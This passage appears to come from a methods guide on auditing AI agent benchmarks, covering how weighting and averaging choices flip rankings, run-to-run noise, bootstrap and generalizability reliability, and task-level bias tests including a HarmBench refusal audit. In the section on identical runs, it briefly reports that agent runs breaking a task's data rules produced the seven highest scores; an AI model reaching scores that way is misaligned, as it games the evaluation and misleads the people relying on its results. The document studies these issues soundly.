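The other two weightings work the same way.

| Mean | Weights | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
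| Arithmetic | 50/30/20 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | A, B, C |
| Arithmetic | Equal thirds | 60.0 | 62.3 | 55.0 | B, A, C |
| Arithmetic | 70/20/10 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | C, A, B |
| Geometric | 50/30/20 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 55.7 | B, A, C |
| Geometric | Equal thirds | 54.5 | 60.7 | 42.8 | B, A, C |
| Geometric | 70/20/10 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 70.8 | A, B, C |

B wins three cells, A wins two and C wins one. The ranges of ranks add something that the wins don't show.

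| System | Best rank | Worst rank | Cells won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (single agent) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| B (team of agents) | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| C (app builder) | 1 | 3 | 1 of 6 |

B wins one more cell than A, but this is poor evidence that B is the better system, because A finishes above B in three of the six cells and never comes last, while B comes last once. C comes last in five cells and wins only when simple tasks have 70% of the weight and a high score on them can make up for a low one on complex tasks, so announcing C as the winner would depend on both of those choices.

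### Thirteen methods and 288 rankings

Nießl and colleagues did the same thing with a real benchmark on a much larger scale. The original study had compared 13 statistical methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 data sets. Its purpose was to compare existing methods, not to promote a new one. The researchers took its results and varied four choices:

- **Data sets (9 options).** They used all 18, or about half of them, selected by having a low or high value of one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients.
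- **Performance measure (2 options).** One measure, the integrated Brier score, checks whether the predicted probabilities are accurate as well as whether they separate patients at high and low risk. The other, the C-index, checks only the separation.
- **Failed runs (4 options).** Some methods occasionally produced no result, so the researchers had to fill in a value. They could use the average of the successful runs, the score of a random guess, or one of two compromises.
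- **Averaging (4 options).** They used the mean, the median, the average rank or the number of first places.

That makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking of the 13 methods. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four had a best rank of second. Even Kaplan-Meier, a reference method that ignores all information about the individual patient, reached third place. Ten of the 13 methods also came last or joint last at least once.

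Because hardly anyone would try 288 combinations to make a favourite look good, Nießl and colleagues tested a more believable kind of cheating, which a researcher could drift into without noticing. Starting from the original study's settings, they picked one method and chose the treatment of failed runs that gave it the best rank. They kept that choice, then chose the averaging, the performance measure and the data sets in the same way, one after another. They repeated this for each method.

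For eight of the 13 methods, these four steps led to the method's best rank across all 288 combinations. Three more methods ended one place below their best. Eleven methods needed at most two changes from the original settings. A few reasonable-looking adjustments can therefore improve a favoured method's rank almost as much as a full search.

The results don't mean that the 13 methods were equally good. One method, which used only ordinary clinical information, ranked first or second in about half the combinations, so the full distribution of ranks is more informative than the best and worst ranks alone. Many of the methods also had similar scores, and ranks exaggerate small differences. Nießl and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other benchmarks, and a benchmark with larger gaps between scores would probably have a more stable ranking.

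To find out which choice mattered most, they used *multidimensional unfolding*, which draws rankings as a map. The map has a point for each of the 288 combinations and a point for each of the 13 methods. A computer moves the points around until each combination lies close to the methods it ranks highly and far from those it ranks low. More precisely, it minimises the sum of

(target distance − distance on the map)²

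over all pairs of a combination and a method, where the target distance rises with the rank. Combinations with similar rankings end up near each other. The researchers then coloured the points by one choice at a time. If changing that choice hardly matters, the colours are mixed together. If it matters a lot, they form separate groups.

The points on the map formed clearly separate groups for the two performance measures, and within each group they clustered roughly by data set. The choice of average usually mattered less, and the treatment of failed runs mattered least. However, replacing the mean with the median in one setting caused the largest single jump on the map. Reducing 13 methods to two dimensions also distorts some distances, so an auditor should check any striking pattern against the actual ranks.

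### Specification curves for AI systems

A *specification curve* is a simpler way to plot the same kind of analysis. It shows the result from every combination of choices, called a specification, in order of size, with a chart underneath showing which choices produced each result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used specification curves to test whether a harness changes how safely a model behaves. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or in one of three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. One harness let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another added a second agent as a critic. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate workers and combined their answers.

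The main curve had 18 specifications. Gringras used all four benchmarks or left out one of two particular benchmarks, used all six models or left out one of two particular models, and either counted unreadable answers as unsafe or excluded them (3 × 3 × 2). Map-reduce made answers less safe in all 18 specifications, each time by a statistically significant amount. The odds of a safe answer with map-reduce were between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a harness, with a median of 0.62.

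A wider analysis varied nine choices over 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. The odds ratio for map-reduce was below 1 in 249 of those 256 and significantly so in 233, although the median effect was smaller, at 0.76. The results for the critic were much less stable. It lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points in the full sample, but significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the specifications in the wider analysis. Someone who published only one of these results could have reported either harm or benefit.

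The curve is strong evidence that map-reduce lowered these benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that map-reduce makes models behave less safely. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the workers usually didn't see the answer options. In a separate test with 200 questions, Gringras gave the workers the options. Four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of the score they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered none. The curve could not show this effect because none of its 18 specifications varied whether the workers saw the options.

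A specification curve also can't reveal errors that affect every specification. In another comparison, two agent products differed by 48 points on a set of factual questions. Gringras read the raw outputs and found that much of the gap came from a scoring program that treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. The specification curve had not exposed this error, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. An auditor should read a sample of outputs before building a grid, because changing how scores are averaged does not correct wrong scores.

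### Finding the choice responsible

The simplest way to find which choice determines the winner is to start from the published settings and change one choice at a time. In the six-cell grid, A wins with 50/30/20 and the arithmetic mean, but loses if we switch to either of the other weightings or to the geometric mean. A also wins with 70/20/10 and the geometric mean together, because the new weights help C against A while the geometric mean penalises C's low score on complex tasks. An auditor who changed only one choice at a time would miss this and conclude that A wins only under the published settings.

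Changing one choice at a time leaves most of a large grid untested. In the study by Nießl and colleagues, it would cover the original settings and 8 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 15 others, or 16 of the 288 combinations.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, constructed an extreme example with 12 yes-or-no choices. Setting the last one to "yes" lowers accuracy by 30 points, but only if six specific others are also set to "yes". An auditor who started with every choice at "no" and changed only the last one would see no effect. The drop occurs in 32 of the 4,096 combinations.

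*Variance-based indices*, also called Sobol' indices, use the whole grid to measure how much each choice contributes to the variation in results. The same problem arises with composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score for each country. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed checking the reliability of country rankings with two analyses. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the designers' choices change, and sensitivity analysis traces that variation back to individual choices. They tried both on the United Nations' technology achievement index.

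If Y is a result such as A's lead over B, each choice has two indices:

- main effect = Var(average of Y for each option) / Var(Y)
- total effect = average of Var(Y when only this choice changes) / Var(Y)

The main effect measures what a choice does on average. The total effect also includes the choice's *interactions*, meaning effects that depend on the other choices. The next table gives A's lead over B in the six cells.

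| | 50/30/20 | Equal thirds | 70/20/10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | +1.4 | −2.3 | +5.1 | +1.4 |
| Geometric mean | −2.1 | −6.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Average | −0.3 | −4.2 | +3.8 | −0.2 |

The variance of the six leads is 13.6. Their averages for the three weightings have a variance of 10.9, so the main effect of the weights is 10.9 / 13.6, or 80%. Their averages for the two types of mean have a variance of 2.7, so the main effect of the type of mean is 20%. The interaction accounts for less than 1%. But for C's lead over A, the weights and the type of mean account for about half each, so an auditor should calculate the indices for the particular comparison in dispute.

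The variance also depends on the size of each lead, although a small change can reverse a close result. Another measure is how often changing one choice alone changes the winner. Changing the type of mean does so in two of the three possible comparisons, the exception being equal weighting. Changing the weights does so in five of six. By this count, the type of mean matters more than its 20% share suggests.

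Main effects can be misleading when choices interact. In a smaller example by Rewolinski and colleagues, two choices each move accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other, and a third always moves it by 4 points. The first two choices have main effects of zero because their ups and downs average out. A simple regression also gives them no importance and ranks the third as most influential. Ranking by total effect correctly puts the first two ahead.

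In real data too, a choice can matter mainly through its interactions with other choices. Rewolinski and colleagues examined 1,728 analyses of a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of the seven choices they varied, whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale had the third-largest total effect, but only 0.1% of that was a main effect. In Gringras's study, the harness alone explained 0.5% of the variation in safety, while the interaction between harness and benchmark explained 1.5%. The map-reduce harness lowered scores by about 19 points on a test of truthfulness but raised them by about 8 on a test of whether models refuse the right requests, and these changes partly cancel in its average effect.

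Calculating total effects requires results for all the relevant combinations. This is easy when the auditor needs only the outcome matrix, but takes a lot of compute when every combination needs new runs. When running them all would take too much compute, Rewolinski and colleagues suggest estimating the indices from a carefully chosen subset of combinations.

### When the grid contains silly combinations

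A sceptic can object that any ranking will look fragile if the grid is large enough. Twelve choices with two options each produce 4,096 combinations, some of which nobody would seriously propose. A single absurd combination can widen a system's range of ranks from first place only to every place from first to last. Rewolinski and colleagues cite recent work arguing that a smaller set of well-justified analyses often gives clearer insights than a massive one.

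This objection applies to part of the study by Nießl and colleagues. Eight of their nine data-set options dropped about half the data, and they found that rankings vary more when there are fewer data sets. A researcher with 18 suitable data sets would normally use them all. But removing the weakest options would only reduce the variation in rankings, not eliminate it, because the choice between the two performance measures had one of the largest effects and both measures came from the original study.

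The share of wins also depends on which options the auditor includes, so it is not a probability, though it is easy to misread as one. In the three-system example, B wins three of six cells. If the auditor adds the harmonic mean as a third option, B wins all three new cells and its share rises from 50% to 67%, although B itself has not changed. An auditor could raise C's share in the same way by adding several weightings close to 70/20/10.

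Every option in the grid needs a reason connected to the claim, and if two options are nearly the same, the grid should contain only one. The auditor should remove combinations that make no sense before seeing their results. For example, a rule for dividing up partial credit has no effect when only complete answers count. The auditor can also ask the vendors of the leading systems to propose options and object to each other's, since a grid chosen by one side could as easily be too small as too large.

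Another answer is to give the combinations different weights according to how plausible they are. Suppose the ranking is for companies whose requests are mostly simple. The auditor might give 70/20/10 a plausibility of 60%, 50/30/20 a plausibility of 30% and equal thirds 10%, and consider the two means equally plausible. A's share of wins then becomes

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%.

C's share is 30% and B's is 25%, so B falls from first to last. These plausibilities are judgements too, and the auditor should publish them next to the unweighted results.

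The most direct test is to look at the cells where the leader loses. If they all depend on an option that few people would defend, the ranking is more robust than its range suggests. But if one ordinary change is enough to make the leader lose, the ranking is fragile, however many cells the grid has. In the three-system example, A loses when the designers replace one common type of average with another.

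### What to publish

The publisher should release the full grid, with the reason for each option, the date when the auditor fixed the list and any combinations left out. A table should give each system's best, median and worst rank and its share of wins. It should also show the gaps between scores, because a system can drop from first to third by half a point or by ten. Publishing the outcome matrix and the code lets readers add options that the auditor missed.

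The most useful single figure is the smallest change that alters which system ranks first. For choices with separate options, this is the smallest number of choices that must change. In the three-system example it is one, since switching to the geometric mean puts B first. For weights, it can be calculated as it was for the complexity tiers. A leads B by 1.4 points with weights of 50/30/20, and each percentage point of weight moved from simple to complex tasks reduces that lead by 0.25 points. Moving 5.6 percentage points therefore makes the two systems tie, at weights of about 44/30/26.

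Readers can then decide whether such a change is reasonable for their own work. A company that knows only roughly how many of its requests are complex could easily be wrong by 6 percentage points, so it should treat A and B as tied. If the leader kept first place until complex tasks made up 60% of the weight, most companies could safely ignore the exact weighting.

The headline should match the results in the grid. A system that comes first in every cell can be called the winner under all the choices tested. For the three-system example, an accurate headline would be "A and B lead, depending on how much complex tasks count and which average is used", with C described as the winner only for mostly simple work scored with an arithmetic mean. Some reversals may come from gaps too small to distinguish from random noise, so the auditor should put error margins on the scores before attributing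 the rank changes to the benchmark's design.

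## Separating the effect of architecture from noise

Suppose the percentages in the three-system example, treated as exact so far, each come from one run on 100 tasks per tier. With weights of 50/30/20, the single agent A leads the team B by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −5.5 to 8.3. With equal weights, B leads by 2.3 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 9.4. Both intervals include zero, so these results don't show that the winner changed.

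The results do show that the weights matter, since switching to equal weights moves the lead by 3.7 points in B's favour. Both leads come from the same results, so most of the noise cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the *standard error* of the change (the typical size of its chance error) is only about 1.2 points. The auditor can say that equal weights help B, but not which system is better under either weighting.

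### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ran every configuration ten times. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In two runs at that setting, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

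Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Some differences are far too large for this variation to explain. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained in R2E-Gym, averaged 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead therefore shrank from 32 points in the minimal harness to half a point in R2E-Gym.

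Scores on a single task can be harder to separate. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148. They ran each of three harnesses 52 times with every model in this table.

| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
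| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 | 0.7455 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 | 0.7446 |
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 | 0.7513 |
| Runs of each harness needed to separate best from worst | 113 | 66 | 39 |

The ranking of the harnesses reverses completely between the first two models. But repeated runs of the same system had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six averages for those two models. If an evaluator had run two harnesses three times each on the same model, the weaker one would have come out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons.

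The last row of the table comes from a standard approximation for the number of runs each system needs:

16 × s² / g²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and g is the gap to detect. For GLM-5.3, that is 16 × 0.0104² / 0.0067², or about 39. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose these gaps after seeing the results, which probably makes the gaps look larger and the required runs fewer than they really are.

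We can test the reversal by comparing the two gaps. OpenCode led pi by 0.0039 with GLM-5.3 Flash but trailed it by 0.0053 with DeepSeek. The gap therefore changed by 0.0092, about three times the standard error of that change, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and describe it as something to test. The GLM-5.3 results offer limited support, because pi's larger gain from that model is measured against the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs. That larger gain also no longer stood out when they scored the programs on flights from a later year.

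All these figures exclude runs that broke the task's data rules. Only ten of the 312 runs with the first two models broke them, but those ten included the seven highest scores. An auditor should look for such runs before estimating noise, since a few of them can inflate both a system's average score and its apparent variability.

### Comparing systems on the same tasks

A *paired comparison* uses the difference between two systems' results on each task. On the 100 complex tasks in the three-system example, suppose again that A and B both solved 20, B alone solved 25 and A alone solved 10. If we treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of B's 15-point lead would be 6.8 points. To pair them, we score each task 1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these values divided by √100, or 5.7 points.

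Pairing helps more when the systems succeed on the same tasks. If B had solved 28 of A's 30 tasks, the standard error would fall to 4.1 points.

A *sign test* is simpler still. It leaves out the tasks on which both systems had the same result and calculates how often coin flips would split the rest at least as unevenly. For a split of 25 to 10, that is about 1.7% of the time. In the small τ-bench experiment by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-4o solved six tasks in its best harness that it failed in its worst, and the reverse happened on two. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

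Two kinds of noise remain in a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs *prediction noise* and the variation due to the choice of questions *data noise*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, an unpaired comparison typically needs a gap of 11 points to reach statistical significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it further, to between 2 and 4.

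Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about repeated runs. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around a model's score by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

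The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single model's score and the other concerns the difference between two models' scores. Variation in problem difficulty is a large source of uncertainty in a single model's score, but much of it cancels when two models are compared on the same problems. Prediction noise does not cancel, so repeated runs help more with ranking models than with estimating how good one model is.

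Repeated runs also make it easy to calculate the wrong interval. Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results, but those results are not independent. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about exactly these 99. Tasks can depend on each other too, for example when several bugs come from one software project. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clusters of related questions, with and without pairing.

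### Resampling the tasks

Formulas are awkward when the final result is a ranking based on tiers, weights and several types of average. An auditor can use a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing a new benchmark from the same source:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Score every system on that same set and rank the systems.
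3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often each system keeps its original rank and how often each pair swaps.

If a benchmark has fixed tiers, the auditor resamples tasks separately within each tier. If tasks come in groups, such as software projects, the auditor resamples whole groups. If each task was run more than once, the auditor should also resample the runs within each task.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used a bootstrap to test the paper's own ranking of eight models, which was based on how consistently each model identified a prompt's structure when asked several times. The bottom two models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of bootstrap samples and the top two in 68% each, but the middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48%. The ranking reliably identified the worst model but not the best. The evaluation was very small, with 22 prompts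 in total and only three for the top model, so rankings from larger benchmarks should be more stable. But Zhou and colleagues used 99 problems and still couldn't distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

The auditor tests a reversal by computing both rankings from every draw. With the three-system example and 100 tasks per tier, switching from 50/30/20 to equal weights would help B in nearly every draw. But A would lead B under the first weighting and trail it under the second in only about 40% of draws.

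Comparing many systems also increases the risk of mistaking noise for a real difference. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analysed six models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

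### Splitting the variance into its sources

Resampling the tasks can't show how models would score in an untested harness. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed to study the dependability of tests, addresses this by splitting the variance in scores among the model, the task, the harness and their interactions. An evaluator can then predict how stable a ranking would be with more tasks or more harnesses.

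Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use this formula for the reliability of a ranking of models:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h)).

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| M | Variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses |
| MT | Model–task interaction: some models do unusually well on some tasks |
| MH | Model–harness interaction: some models do unusually well in some harnesses |
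| E | Residual: chance differences between runs, and advantages specific to one model, task and harness together |
| t | Number of tasks |
| h | Number of harnesses |

M is the signal and the other three variances are noise. Reliability is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models and 0 if it reflects none of them. If all the models face the same tasks and harnesses, a hard task or a poor harness lowers every model's score, so neither has a term of its own.

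Because each result is a pass or a fail, Hardy and colleagues measure the variances on the scale of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On that scale, the usual value for the residual variance is π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose M is 1, MH is 1, MT is 2 and E is 3.29. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, reliability is

1 / (1 + 2/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) = 0.64.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
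| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.75 |

Adding tasks barely raises reliability because the model–harness term stays at 1/2 regardless of the number of tasks. Spreading the original 100 runs over more harnesses and fewer tasks raises reliability to 0.75.

If the ranking is of systems, a good match between a model and its harness is part of what the benchmark should reward. The signal is then M + H + MH, where H is the variance between harnesses, and only the task-related terms count as noise. Suppose that H is 1 and the task–harness interaction is 2. With 50 tasks, the reliability of the system ranking is

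3 / (3 + (2 + 2 + 3.29)/50) = 0.95.

The same results can therefore support a very reliable ranking of systems and a mediocre ranking of models.

A single run per combination doesn't show how much of E comes from random variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs for this reason.

### What the theory shows about agent benchmarks

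Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Their main results come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each effort setting as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index and have only three to eight tasks each. The researchers used them to check one finding about combining benchmarks.

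| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. With unlimited tasks, reliability for models would rise by at most 0.10, and by less than 0.01 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified.

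The researchers also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers.

Combining benchmarks improved reliability more than enlarging them. For a ranking of models across many kinds of agent work, projected reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread across all nine. Reliability rose because a model's special advantage on one benchmark counts for less in a broader average. The Harbor Index results showed a similar pattern. The gain applies only to claims about agent work in general, so a company that needs bug fixes has little reason to spend its budget on web browsing tasks.

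Combining benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000. The researchers project that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly $8,100 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, usually a general-purpose one and one or two built for that kind of task. Agreement may be lower between such different harnesses than between two general-purpose ones.

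Many model–harness combinations are also missing. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and two harnesses but only 26 of the 48 possible pairings, so just two models ran in both harnesses. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one did. Estimates of model–harness interaction on these two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical analysis. Low reliability for models on them may partly reflect a lack of evidence, and doesn't prove that harnesses change how the models rank. The estimates for CORE-Bench Hard are better supported, with 56 pairings of 34 models and three harnesses.

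Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones will have low reliability when all the models are about equally good. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating reliability as the set of models changes.

### Spending an evaluation budget

An evaluator should start with a small pilot that includes repeated runs and, for a claim about models, at least two harnesses. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the variation between runs on their benchmark. The evaluator should then spend the rest of the budget on the largest source of noise that matters for the claim.

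| Largest source of noise | What to add |
| --- | --- |
| Chance differences between identical runs | Runs per task |
| Model–task interaction | Tasks |
| Model–harness interaction | Harnesses |
| Model–benchmark interaction | Benchmarks |

A claim that names one harness doesn't need the third row, and a claim about one kind of work doesn't need the fourth.

For a fixed number of runs, the best split between tasks and harnesses makes MT/t equal to MH/h. In the worked example, with about 100 runs per model, that means 14 tasks and seven harnesses, which gives a reliability of 0.76. Using 20 tasks and five harnesses gives 0.75, so the two extra harnesses would hardly be worth setting up. Very small sets of tasks may also leave out whole task types.

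Repeating runs makes more sense when new tasks are expensive to write. To estimate one system's score as precisely as possible, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task as

√((W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)),

where W is the average variance between runs on the same task and B is the variance in success rates between tasks. W/B was about 0.28 on their benchmark, so five runs per task would be best if a new task cost as much as 88 runs. Agent runs can be long and expensive, which lowers the number. Paired comparisons raise it, because differences in difficulty partly cancel.

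An evaluator using an existing benchmark may not need to run every task. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks would usually give the same verdict on each pair of systems as the full benchmark. The analysis allowed an error rate of up to 5% and let up to a quarter of the comparisons stay undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench needed 25%, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite exceeded these limits even with 95% of its tasks, mainly because too many pairs stayed undecided. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when a system had to win by at least 5 or 10 points, because a verdict no longer depended on one or two tasks. Huang recommends that, before looking at partial results, evaluators choose the smallest lead that would change their decision.

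### Why a reliable ranking can still be biased

Hardy and colleagues warn that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid, because it can produce the same ranking every time and still measure the wrong thing.

In the room-booking example, app builder C would earn points in every run for the 12 unneeded features. Scoring more apps with similar checklists would narrow the error margins around its lead, and the reliability formula for systems would count those points as signal.

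## Finding the individual tasks that favour one architecture

An auditor can use the outcome matrix to find the tasks that give one architecture its advantage. The auditor has to compare teams with single agents that are about equally good overall. If the teams in the matrix are better overall, a list of the tasks they solve more often than single agents will include most of the benchmark.

Educational testers have long had the same problem with groups of students. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) reviews the main ways to detect it. In an audit, the groups are architectures and the questions are tasks.

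### A worked example

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups only within each band. Suppose an auditor has results for 20 teams and 20 single agents, with ten of each in a weaker band and ten in a stronger one. Their results on one task are as follows.

| Band | Teams: solved / failed | Single agents: solved / failed | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
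| Weaker | 6 / 4 | 2 / 8 | 6 |
| Stronger | 9 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 6 |

The odds of success are successes divided by failures. In the weaker band they are 6/4 = 1.5 for teams and 2/8 = 0.25 for single agents, so the odds ratio is 6. To combine the bands, the auditor multiplies team successes by single-agent failures in each band, divides by the number of systems in the band, and adds up the results. The auditor then does the same with team failures and single-agent successes, and divides the first sum by the second:

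(6 × 8/20 + 9 × 4/20) / (4 × 2/20 + 1 × 6/20) = 4.2 / 0.7 = 6.

A common odds ratio of 1 means that the task favours neither architecture. By the usual cut-offs in educational testing, a ratio above about 1.5 is a moderate effect and one above about 1.9 is large. A ratio of 6 means that if a single agent has a 50% chance of solving the task, an equally able team has an 86% chance.

The test also estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. Systems in the weaker band solved the task eight times and those in the stronger band 15 times. If architecture made no difference, teams would account for about half of these successes, or 11.5, but they had 15. The test statistic is

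(|15 − 11.5| − 0.5)² / 2.25 = 4.0,

where 2.25 is the variance of the teams' successes under chance. This gives p ≈ 0.046, just below the usual 5% threshold.

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a task that favours teams in one band and single agents in the other. If the two groups swapped results in the stronger band, the common odds ratio would be only about 1.2. Logistic regression can detect both patterns:

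log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × team + b₃ × ability × team,

where p is the chance of success and "team" is 1 for teams and 0 for single agents. If b₃ is zero, b₂ measures an advantage that is the same at every level of ability. If b₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with ability.

### Deciding what a flagged task means

A flagged task may still be fair. As Cichrová and colleagues explain, DIF is a sign that a question depends on a second ability besides the main one. If that ability is part of what the test should measure, it may be reasonable to keep the question. If not, the testers should reword or remove it.

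To find the second ability, an auditor should read the task, its tests and the logs of successful and failed runs from both architectures. Suppose the task is to replace an outdated command in 12 separate services. The logs might show that the teams divided the services among their members, while the single agents ran out of context after the eighth service. Dividing the work is a real advantage on large jobs, so the task should stay if the benchmark claims to cover them.

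But the logs might show that both architectures fixed all 12 services, and that the single agents failed only because the tests checked for a report in a folder that the instructions didn't name and the team harness uses by default. The auditor can name the folder in the instructions and run the task again. If the gap closes, the missing folder name was probably the cause.

Reading logs from more than one model helps. Vats and Golev found that each of their three harnesses had its own pattern of failures. The pattern recurred with both models they tested, so they concluded that it came from the harness.

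### The HarmBench audit

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. The researchers sorted 81 models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, using results on 398 prompts. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 open ones, whose weights can be downloaded.

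The cut-offs come from simulating 5,000 sets of results in which the group made no difference. The loose cut-off treats each prompt separately, so chance alone would flag about 20 of the 398. The strict cut-off has a 5% chance of flagging even one prompt by mistake.

| Comparison | Flagged at the loose cut-off | Flagged at the strict cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 94 (23.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |
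| Closed and open | 41 (10.3%) | 0 |

The closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts and the open ones 50.7%, but no prompt reached the strict cut-off once the researchers had matched models on ability. A large difference in overall scores therefore doesn't imply that particular prompts favour one group.

The results for OpenAI and Anthropic depended on how the researchers matched the models. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each kind, the number of strict flags fell from 13 to one. Models with the same total score can handle copyrighted text differently, so the test could flag copyright prompts that are normal for that kind of request. But the researchers warn that the narrower matching may hide real differences between developers, because it relies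 on the same prompts they were testing.

An auditor of agent benchmarks should try both kinds of matching. Matching on total score shows which tasks favour teams more than the whole benchmark does, while matching within a task type shows which tasks favour teams more than similar tasks do. If teams lead by the same margin on every task with independent parts, only total-score matching would flag those tasks.

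### How flagged questions affect close rankings

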